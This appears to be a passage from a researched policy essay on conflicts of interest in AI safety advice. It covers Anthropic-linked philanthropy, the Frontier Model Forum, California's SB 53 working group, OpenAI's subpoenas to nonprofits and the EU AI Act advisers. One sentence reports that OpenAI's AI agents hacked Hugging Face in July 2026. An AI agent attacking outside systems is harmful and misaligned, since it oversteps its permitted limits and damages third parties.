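TNW raised a related worry that a sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the philanthropic budget for checking AI companies, perhaps just as the companies were looking to save money on safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would produce $37 billion. The worry is reasonable for future grants but applies less to Coefficient's existing grants, which have come mostly from Facebook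 money.

### Which way the shares push

A funder that owns shares in a lab may or may not gain from regulation. For example, a hypothetical foundation holds $1 billion of shares in one lab and gives $5 million a year to a policy nonprofit that is advising a legislature on a bill. The table assumes that the shares are the foundation's only assets and that all its grants grow or shrink with their value.

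| Effect of the bill | Lab's value | Foundation's shares | Nonprofit's yearly grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burdens the lab and leaves rivals alone | −5% | −$50 million | −$250,000 |
| Hampers rivals and leaves the lab alone | +5% | +$50 million | +$250,000 |
| Costs the lab 3%, but brings it 5% in business from rivals | +2% | +$20 million | +$100,000 |

In the first case the foundation has a financial reason to oppose the bill, and in the other two it has a reason to support it. Real bills tend to look like the third case. A compulsory audit costs every lab money, but it will hardly affect a rich lab that already pays for outside testing, while a smaller competitor might have to delay a product. A rule against releasing models for anyone to download would hurt Meta more than Anthropic, which sells access to its models instead. If the same bill also made labs wait months for approval before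 each release, Anthropic could easily lose more than it gained.

People who follow these bills closely disagree about whether regulation would benefit Anthropic's shareholders. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* records that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. His accusation implies that the shareholders would gain from regulation. Levine's 2023 argument that strict rules would burden the leading labs implies that they would lose. Each man had a reason to prefer his own answer, because Sacks's profession invests in start-ups and Levine spoke for a foundation whose main donor owned Anthropic shares.

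The last column of the table shows how little the lab's share price affects the adviser. The foundation gains or loses ten times the value of the grant, but the grant changes by only 5%, or $250,000. If the foundation also owned $9 billion of other assets, the grant would change by $25,000. But the nonprofit would lose the whole $5 million if it annoyed the foundation enough to be dropped. Its staff therefore have far more reason to care about what the foundation's directors think of the bill than about the lab's share price, and the directors may well take a position that would cost the foundation money.

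Moskovitz appears to be such a case. On the day of the share offering, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. If Congress made them slow down, Anthropic's shares would presumably fall. Even if he gave up nothing by making the statement, as a cynic could argue, his grantees now know that they can call for a slowdown without offending him.

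A funder's shares can matter even when there is no bill. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, so the investigators' main backers had once invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. In theory, a damning report would have helped Anthropic. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that these ties affected the findings, and OpenAI presumably knew who funded Redwood when it asked for help.

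### The Frontier Model Forum before Congress

The Frontier Model Forum gets its support directly from AI companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. It has allocated more than $10 million of industry money to research and evaluations in AI security, so researchers who never deal with an AI company may still be paid with AI company money.

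In June 2026 the forum's director, Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, promised a House subcommittee on cybersecurity to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He kept to that in the legal sense, since testimony isn't a lobbying contact under federal law. In the ordinary sense he did recommend policies:

- Policymakers should strengthen the existing channels through which labs share information about threats, "rather than creating entirely new channels". The forum runs one of the existing ones.
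- The government should clarify what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could see information that they give to agencies voluntarily.
- Protecting critical infrastructure requires action against "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The forum's members own many of the models that others would copy.

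All of this would suit the six companies and might also be good policy. Unauthorised copying can strip out a model's safeguards, for example, so a legislator with no interest in protecting Anthropic's revenue could still want to stop it. It was harder for the subcommittee to notice that Meserole did not discuss compulsory testing, liability or audits, which would have cost his members money. He could fairly reply that the hearing was about cybersecurity and that his forum takes no position on such measures. But a body that is funded by six competing companies and is not allowed to lobby will naturally talk most about the things they all want.

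Meserole's factual claims were easier to check. He argued that the latest models' hacking skills had followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. As evidence, he cited an early 2025 forecast that scores on a well-known programming test would reach 87% a year later. Leading models had scored about 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos 93%. This evidence was useful to the subcommittee, though saying that everything is on trend also makes new laws seem less urgent. However, he also said plainly that his members' models posed credible risks to water, energy and hospital systems, which someone simply speaking for the industry would not volunteer.

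The forum also named its members on the first page, which is more than most nonprofits disclose. A grantee of Coefficient or the Ford Foundation could have given the same evidence without mentioning that its funder had owned shares in a lab.

### The charge that safety groups serve Anthropic

In September 2026 several critics, most of them on the American right, made accusations based on these funding ties. Bass posted the fullest of these on 14 September, claiming that Anthropic's rising value enriches the foundations that fund safety groups and AI journalism. Bass argued that those groups then frighten the public, which creates demand for evaluators such as METR and for regulation that favours Anthropic. Three days later the Washington Examiner published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom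 Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI evaluators to the "censorship industry" that the group believes grew up around social media.

Dustin Moskovitz's fortune pays for a large share of AI safety work, and people move between Anthropic, its funders and the groups that study the company. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving conceded that it had "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in the field and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

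The claim of financial dependence is much weaker. Bass argued that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail with it. But Good Ventures had $7.9 billion in assets before Moskovitz transferred any Anthropic shares, so it could survive Anthropic's collapse. Bass also described METR's staff as "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong because METR refuses money from AI labs. Coefficient took up AI safety about ten years ago, before Anthropic existed, so the hope of profit from Anthropic can't explain its initial interest, though it could help explain why that interest has lasted.

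The Foundation for Freedom Online based its criticism more on METR's associations than on money. It objected to the political views of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. Federal funding is worth disclosing, but it isn't evidence that anyone serves Anthropic, particularly when the White House has been openly hostile to the company.

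The size of the network has been exaggerated too. In June 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*. The New York Post's summary, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, divided the total into $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion "publicly pledged". The second figure is the same as the one Transformer calculated in March for the charitable pledges of Anthropic's founders. Those pledges are for charity in general, including malaria nets, and nobody has promised the money to AI campaigns. If the figure came from those pledges, about 86% of the report's total was money the founders had not yet given to anyone.

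Berger had already told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The behaviour of safety groups is better evidence than anything their funders could say. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) issued a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It announced that CAIS had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute also signed. CAIS was an Open Philanthropy grantee, so on Bass's theory it should have been one of the last groups to attack Anthropic at such a moment.

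This example has limits. CAIS's founder, Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and another signatory co-founded xAI, so a critic could easily attribute the statement to financial motives. We also can't infer anything from it about groups that stayed silent. A fairer test would compare what Coefficient's grantees and similar groups without its money have said about Anthropic over several years, and about the same bills. This would at least show whether the grantees are less critical of the company.

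The same accusation applies to the other side. The New York Post's article quoted Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, complaining about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Build American AI is a nonprofit that gets money from Leading the Future, a political committee whose large donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They have at least as large a stake in AI law as Moskovitz does, and they have not given their shares away. Leamer could still be right about the safety groups, and his opinions may not come from industry money. But a staffer who discounts METR because of its donors' friends should discount Build American AI much more.

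### Election money

The same donors and companies also spend on elections. AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, a campaign finance watchdog, treated OpenAI and Anthropic as parts of one industry buying influence, although the two companies have backed groups with opposing aims.

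Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It generally supports candidates who favour light regulation. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three allied super PACs, backs candidates who support AI safety laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Journalists assumed the money would pay for campaigning, until Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the terms of the gift forbade this. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the assumption.

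Leading the Future has been more open about its donors than Public First Action, the main group on the AI safety side. As a super PAC, Leading the Future has to name its donors, but Build American AI, the nonprofit it funds, does not. Public First Action doesn't have to either. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action's lack of transparency, which is to the publication's credit, since its own funder is closer to the safety side.

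A charity that advises Congress can't take part in election campaigns, but its donors can fund both the charity and campaigns. Anthropic has explained its gift to Public First Action by listing the rules it wants, including compulsory testing and independent evaluation of the riskiest models. Suppose an evaluator funded partly by Anthropic staff visits a senator to recommend independent evaluation. The senator may suspect that agreeing will bring friendly advertisements at the next election, or that refusing will bring hostile ones, even if the evaluator knows nothing about the advertisements and has held its view for a decade.

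A senator who shares a donor with an adviser has a conflict of interest, because the wish to be re-elected can distort the senator's judgment of a bill. The shared donor alone does not give the adviser a conflict, even if it looks suspicious. The adviser can help by telling the senator's office at the outset if a major donor also spends on elections, and by putting the advice in writing so that people with other donors can check it.

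Individual employees also give to candidates, and the law makes those gifts public. By March 2026 Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians who favour AI regulation, according to Transformer. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

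## SB 53: state-appointed experts and a demand for donor lists

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people to advise California on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed the bill. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and Jennifer Chayes was dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that follows much of their advice. While the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand donor records from nonprofits that had criticised the company, including one of the bill's main backers.

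### The governor's working group

Newsom named the three leaders, and they recruited colleagues from their own institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 authors, all affiliated with Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, and 11 of them also worked at Stanford or Berkeley.

The report contains no statement of its authors' shares, consulting work, company posts or research grants. It lists Li only as a Stanford professor, although she was also running World Labs, her AI start-up. It lists Helen Toner, one of the reviewers, under her Georgetown research centre and doesn't mention her time on OpenAI's board. The authors wrote that they had acted in their "own, independent capacity", meaning only that they weren't speaking for their universities.

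They did disclose one intellectual tie. Their proposal for reporting AI incidents to the government builds on a federal advisory committee's recommendation, and they acknowledged in a footnote that some of them had helped write that recommendation. They did not say whether any of them owned part of an AI company.

The lack of declarations of interest is odd, because the report discusses conflicts of interest elsewhere. It describes how tobacco companies paid for research organisations that would call for more studies. It also recommends that when outsiders test a model before its release, the public should know whether the developer paid them and restricted what they could disclose. A page of declarations would have applied the same standard to the report itself. Under the National Academies' rules, Li's company post might well have kept her off the group.

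The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. It received more than 60, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter. The form required only an email address. Names and employers were optional, and the form had no question about financial interests. The group promised not to publish the comments or attribute them to anyone.

Anonymity may have encouraged a lab employee to be frank, but it also hid who had influenced the text. After the comments came in, the authors strengthened their criticism of rules based solely on computing power and added a discussion of constitutional objections to compulsory disclosure. Either change could have come from a law professor or from a company that wanted fewer rules. Some respondents published their own comments. Fathom, a nonprofit, recommended certifying AI companies and told the group that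 it had sponsored a California bill on that kind of certification, so anyone reading its comment could take the sponsorship into account.

### What reached SB 53

The authors wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill, but several of their recommendations closely match the descriptions of SB 53 in Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, and Mithani (2025), *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*.

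| Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Labs should publish their safety practices and the results of tests before release | Certain developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release or substantially change a model |
| Developers should report harmful incidents to the government | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
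| The law should protect whistleblowers | Employees of large AI developers get protection |
| Outsiders should assess risks, with legal protection for researchers who test models | No compulsory audits and no special protection for outside researchers |
| Rules should not depend on computing power alone, or on general measures of company size | The statute covers models above a set amount of training computation, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |

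The group's advice doesn't explain every match between its report and SB 53. Senator Wiener's office had announced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in February 2025, before the draft report appeared, and SB 1047 would also have required labs to disclose their safety practices. The clearest sign of influence is that Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 in July, a few weeks after the final report. Legislators also departed from the group's advice. An Assembly committee added compulsory audits that month, but they were removed before Newsom signed the bill at the end of September.

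### More independent, or only more official?

State appointment improved on the way SB 1047 had been written. None of the group's leaders was sponsoring a bill, so none had the conflict of obligation that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had. They published their reasoning in a document that opponents could answer, whereas CAIS had advised on SB 1047 in private. The reviewers also held a fair range of views. Yoshua Bengio has warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Arvind Narayanan is sceptical of such forecasts.

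But appointing an adviser doesn't remove the adviser's financial interests. Li still had the same company and the same investors after Newsom chose her. Having Newsom select the experts also introduced his own interest in what they recommended. He had just vetoed a bill that the legislature had passed comfortably, and he would look wiser if experts recommended something milder. The federal rules on balance and undue influence in advisory committees don't apply to a governor's advisers.

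There is little sign that Li's ties distorted the result. The final report states that evidence of AI models helping novices towards biological and other weapons had grown since the veto, and it calls for compulsory disclosure by developers. Someone trying to protect start-up investors from regulation would be unlikely to include either point. But the report proposes nothing like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which Li had objected to. Nobody can trace that omission to her, because the report had 23 authors and the governor had made his own objections clear.

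The group's advice was certainly more official and more open to challenge than CAIS's. Whether it was more independent depends on facts about the authors' finances that the state did not ask them to publish.

### What OpenAI demanded

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding mission when it took billions of dollars from investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). He also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and in February 2025 he offered to buy the company. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment.

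In a lawsuit, each side can use subpoenas to demand documents from outsiders. OpenAI sent them to at least seven nonprofits:

- Encode
- The Midas Project, a watchdog group
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)
- Eko, a campaign group
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation

Encode, then called Encode Justice, sponsored SB 1047 and later worked on SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 for CAIS's lobbying arm. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August 2025. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had called first.

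Kwon also published the nine requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI's conduct, reprints them in full. Most of them concerned Musk, his attempt to buy OpenAI, or Meta, which Musk had reportedly tried to involve in that bid. In three requests not limited to those subjects, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates; all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance; and all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

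That last request would have covered Encode's messages to legislators about a bill that OpenAI was itself lobbying on. In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important duties. Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments "for harmonization with other standards". By either account, OpenAI wanted the text changed, and the messages would have shown it how the bill's supporters were answering its case for the change.

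The other demands were similarly broad. OpenAI asked The Midas Project about all its funders and about OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The subpoena to LASST covered SB 1047 and another state bill, AB 501, according to Michael Page, a former litigator quoted by thezvi. Page disclosed that he had once worked at OpenAI and had since collaborated with several of the groups.

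### Who had a link to Musk

Encode had the clearest connection to the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, a document in which someone who is not a party to a case offers the court their views, supporting some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief. Page said that The Midas Project, LASST and Eko had filed none. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation had published a petition from more than 50 organisations, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, which asked the state to intervene.

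Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. According to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. This indirect connection is weak evidence that Musk influenced Encode, since advising a funder isn't the same as funding. But it explains why OpenAI named the institute in its requests, and a legislator relying on Encode would have had reason to ask about it.

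Encode formally refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said that OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and declined to provide the rest. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish", which denies funding from Musk but does not identify any donors.

CANI also denied taking Musk's money. Its spokesperson told Politico (2025) that its funders included Larry Lessig, a Harvard professor. Lessig was one of the 24 reviewers of the report by the governor's working group, so a donor to a campaign against OpenAI had reviewed advice to the state on regulating companies like it. The report lists only his Harvard post. His donation seems to reflect an opinion, not a hope of profit. In science advice, that would make it a bias rather than a conflict of interest, but it was still worth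 disclosing in the acknowledgements.

OpenAI's evidence of a link between CANI and Musk was sometimes very thin. For example, OpenAI was suspicious because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The LLC belonged to an elderly couple who had named it after their street's old name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

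### What the courts decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to answer. The closest decision came at the end of August 2025, when a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from further discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge found those subjects must wait. The ruling weakened the basis for some of OpenAI's requests to Encode, but it did not settle the demands for donor lists or messages about SB 53.

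Calvin also said the magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's wider conduct in discovery. Kwon said discovery had closed by the time Calvin told the full story in October. It had therefore ended without giving OpenAI what it wanted from Encode or producing a ruling that the demand was improper. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

### A fair question or intimidation?

OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was transparency about who funded these groups and whether the funders "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Futurism reports that the company was also interested in Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, who had both invested in Anthropic. Kwon argued that Encode had entered the dispute voluntarily, that its funding was not fully disclosed, and that it was surprising for a safety group to side with Musk.

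This is partly right, because a funder with shares in a rival lab could gain from a law that burdens OpenAI, and legislators could not have learned of that interest from California's lobbying reports. Page pointed out that Encode's amicus brief already included information about its funding, but a state senator is unlikely to look in a brief filed in federal court.

Kwon's surprise is less convincing. Many people who worry about AI safety opposed OpenAI's restructuring because it threatened to weaken the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they did not need Musk's money to reach the same view. Page added that Encode, The Midas Project, LASST and Eko had all publicly criticised Musk.

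The groups argued that the real purpose was to intimidate critics. They noted that the bill was pending at the time and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow the restructuring. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that Encode had probably spoken in confidence to OpenAI employees about a bill designed to protect whistleblowers. If OpenAI could read those messages, its staff would have good reason not to contact the next campaign.

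Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which lawyers then negotiate down. That reasonably describes how litigation often works, but on Calvin's account OpenAI did not respond to Encode's objection, so the two sides never negotiated a narrower request. Timothy Lee, a journalist quoted by thezvi, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases. He also thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly.

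Outsiders can't determine what OpenAI intended, but they can more easily judge the breadth of its requests. OpenAI had a plausible legal reason to ask whether Musk was paying Encode, because it had counterclaims against him, but much less reason to ask for everything Encode had written about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power". He said he might be risking his career by writing it.

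### What it cost the nonprofits

Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. A subpoena is expensive even for a group with nothing to hand over, because the group needs a lawyer to object properly. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism". None of the groups seems to have published its legal bill.

The Midas Project said insurers refused to cover it after the subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article from The Verge. Without insurance, a watchdog may have to pay for its own defence if a company sues it over something it published, so the refusal could discourage criticism long after the Musk case ends.

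The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September 2025, but Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to reveal that OpenAI had demanded Encode's private messages about the bill. Legislators therefore voted without knowing about that demand. Calvin told Goldman that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. The demands do not appear to have changed Encode's advice, since it kept supporting the bill.

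### Who should be able to ask

Under a general disclosure rule, everyone who advises on a bill answers the same questions, and the answers go to the legislature or the public. OpenAI instead chose which groups to question, and all seven had opposed it in some dispute. The answers would have gone to OpenAI's lawyers. A legislator deciding whether to trust Encode would have learned only what OpenAI chose to release, and it would naturally have released whatever hurt Encode most.

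OpenAI did try a more general route with CANI. It complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission that the group had broken state lobbying law and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). A complaint can also be used to harass an opponent, but the commission decides what to investigate and applies the same law to OpenAI's allies. The outcome of this complaint is unclear. O'Leary, who signed it, had been Newsom's chief of staff, so companies' advisers have ties worth disclosing too.

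OpenAI would also have had funding to declare under a general rule. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* that people working with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a Californian child-safety campaign, discovered in 2026 that OpenAI had been funding it without their knowledge. Critics could not have used the Musk lawsuit to find this out, because only the parties to a case can issue subpoenas in it.

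The argument for donor privacy that prevailed in *Bonta* is at least as strong when the party seeking donors' names is a company that their money is being used to criticise. A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring every group that sponsors, supports or opposes an AI bill to disclose its large funders' stakes in affected companies without naming the funders. Both Encode and OpenAI's child-safety coalition would have had to make this disclosure, but without handing over any emails.

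## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, collected declarations of interests from some of its AI advisers in 2018, when it began the work that led to the EU AI Act. It later refused to release them. California did not require the experts who shaped SB 53 to publish their financial interests.

The Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of each use. It also puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act states these duties only in outline, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. Outside advisers worked on both the Act and the code.

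### Who sat on the High-Level Expert Group

The Commission picked 52 people from 500 applicants for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The group wrote ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, and then recommendations on policy and investment. Critics complained that industry had too many seats. The table gives counts from Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner (Breton, 2022); Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*; and EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

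| Count | Members | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | 50 | 23 (46%) | 6 |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 (50%), including lobbying associations | 10 |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 (46%) | 6 |

The totals differ at least partly because some members left and the Commission replaced them. Industry had about half the seats on any count, and some companies had more influence than a single seat would give them. SAP, a German software company, had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope, a trade association with its own seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The European Trade Union Confederation, by contrast, got a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up.

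Breton defended the group's makeup by saying it needed people who develop and use AI, from companies of different sizes and sectors. That is a fair reason to include companies, but it doesn't explain why they needed half the seats. According to internal documents found by EUobserver, officials had originally planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society.

The seats held by Google, IBM and Airbus raised a question of balance. Everyone knew whom those members worked for, and the Commission did not expect them to be neutral. But experts who joined in a personal capacity, many of them academics, had to be free of conflicts of interest and file declarations, which Breton said the Commission had scrutinised.

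EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, ran a laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft. Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. He was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank whose corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

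Both men denied a conflict. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom. Renda said that he had applied for the chair in the ordinary way and that Google had taken no part in the selection. This answer has some merit, since even the National Academies' rules make an exception for some company research money. But it doesn't answer an objection from Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, who told EUobserver that critics of big technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. The people in such posts may be sincere and still lead policymakers to overestimate how common their view is.

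When EUobserver asked for the declarations, the Commission refused to release them because they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Floridi and Renda declared these ties and the Commission accepted them, or whether the declarations left the ties out.

### The missing red lines

The evidence of influence on the group's text is better than in most of the American cases. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of listing uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger said that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry members threatened to leave if it stayed.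 The published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead.

The main account of this argument comes from Metzinger, who lost it. But Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC separately told Klöver and Fanta that DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure the "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. So two members from different organisations described people with a commercial interest demanding a change that the group then made. Their accounts are much stronger evidence than a grant. They don't show that everyone with a corporate salary took the corporate side, since Bergmann had helped write the list.

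The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control, this time after academics objected. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw over it. The two academics seem to have thought the scenarios unrealistic. In the terms of science advice, that looks like bias, although anyone suspicious of Floridi's Google funding could see a conflict of interest. Industry did not win every argument. The group rejected a suggestion from Google's representative to paste part of the company's ethics guidelines into the text.

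Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", meaning that it debated ethics to postpone regulation, but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The guidelines were not binding, and two members complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's 2020 policy paper had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. The Act as adopted does ban some uses of AI outright, including two that industry had kept from becoming red lines in 2019: certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

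### The Future of Life Institute and general-purpose models

One member of the expert group, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In 2021 he led the investment in Anthropic in which Dustin Moskovitz took part, and the institute began lobbying on the AI Act.

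The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A model that could write, translate and program had no single purpose, so it might have escaped most of the rules. The institute wanted the Act to cover these models and to put duties on the companies that build them. It argued that the burden would otherwise fall on smaller European firms that adapt a model but cannot see how it was made. It took this position more than a year before ChatGPT's release brought the issue to most politicians' attention.

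The institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. But journalists who consulted the institute's entry in the EU Transparency Register in spring 2023 reported that its main funder was the Musk Foundation. Each entry covers a single year's budget, so a very large gift can pay for a decade of lobbying and be missing from most of that decade's entries.

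None of these donors had an obvious financial reason to want the rules. Duties on general-purpose models cost Anthropic money, so Tallinn's investment in the company would, if anything, have given him a reason to prefer a weaker law. Musk's position is harder to judge after he founded xAI in 2023, for the same reasons as with SB 1047. The institute's conviction that advanced AI could be catastrophic explains its campaign better than its donors' financial interests do. That conviction is a bias, and many people in Brussels had the opposite bias.

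The institute also runs a widely used website on the Act, with the full text, summaries and a tool that helps companies work out whether they must comply. Its head of EU policy and research, Risto Uuk, edits a newsletter on the law. Pielke's term "stealth issue advocate" might seem to apply here, since people who look up an article of the Act aren't seeking a campaigner's opinion. But the website names the institute as its operator, and anyone can check a summary against the legal text beside it.

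The risk lies more in the choice of stories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from 2025, relays the charge that large technology companies had "weaponised the US government" against EU rules. It then cites a Euronews report that American companies were still "very proactive" in work on the code. The pairing is fair, but a reader who relied on the newsletter alone would get only news chosen by one side of the debate.

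Companies lobbied against the same provisions. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. Google and Microsoft argued that the main duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models to self-regulation, which suited Mistral, a French AI company that had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then an adviser to Mistral and owned shares in it. Because the provisions would regulate Mistral, his interest was more direct than that of any of the institute's donors. He also knew the officials who were negotiating the provisions.

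Each side got part of what it wanted. The Act covers general-purpose models, as the institute had asked. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 with the German group LobbyControl, argues that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties during 36 hours of talks in December 2023. They left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so "severely" is their judgment, but this certainly postponed many of the arguments to the drafting of the code.

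### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to write the code. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, identifying risks, reducing risks, and governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was another of the thirteen. Both also had a role in the California report, which Bommasani was working on that winter as first author and Bengio reviewed in draft.

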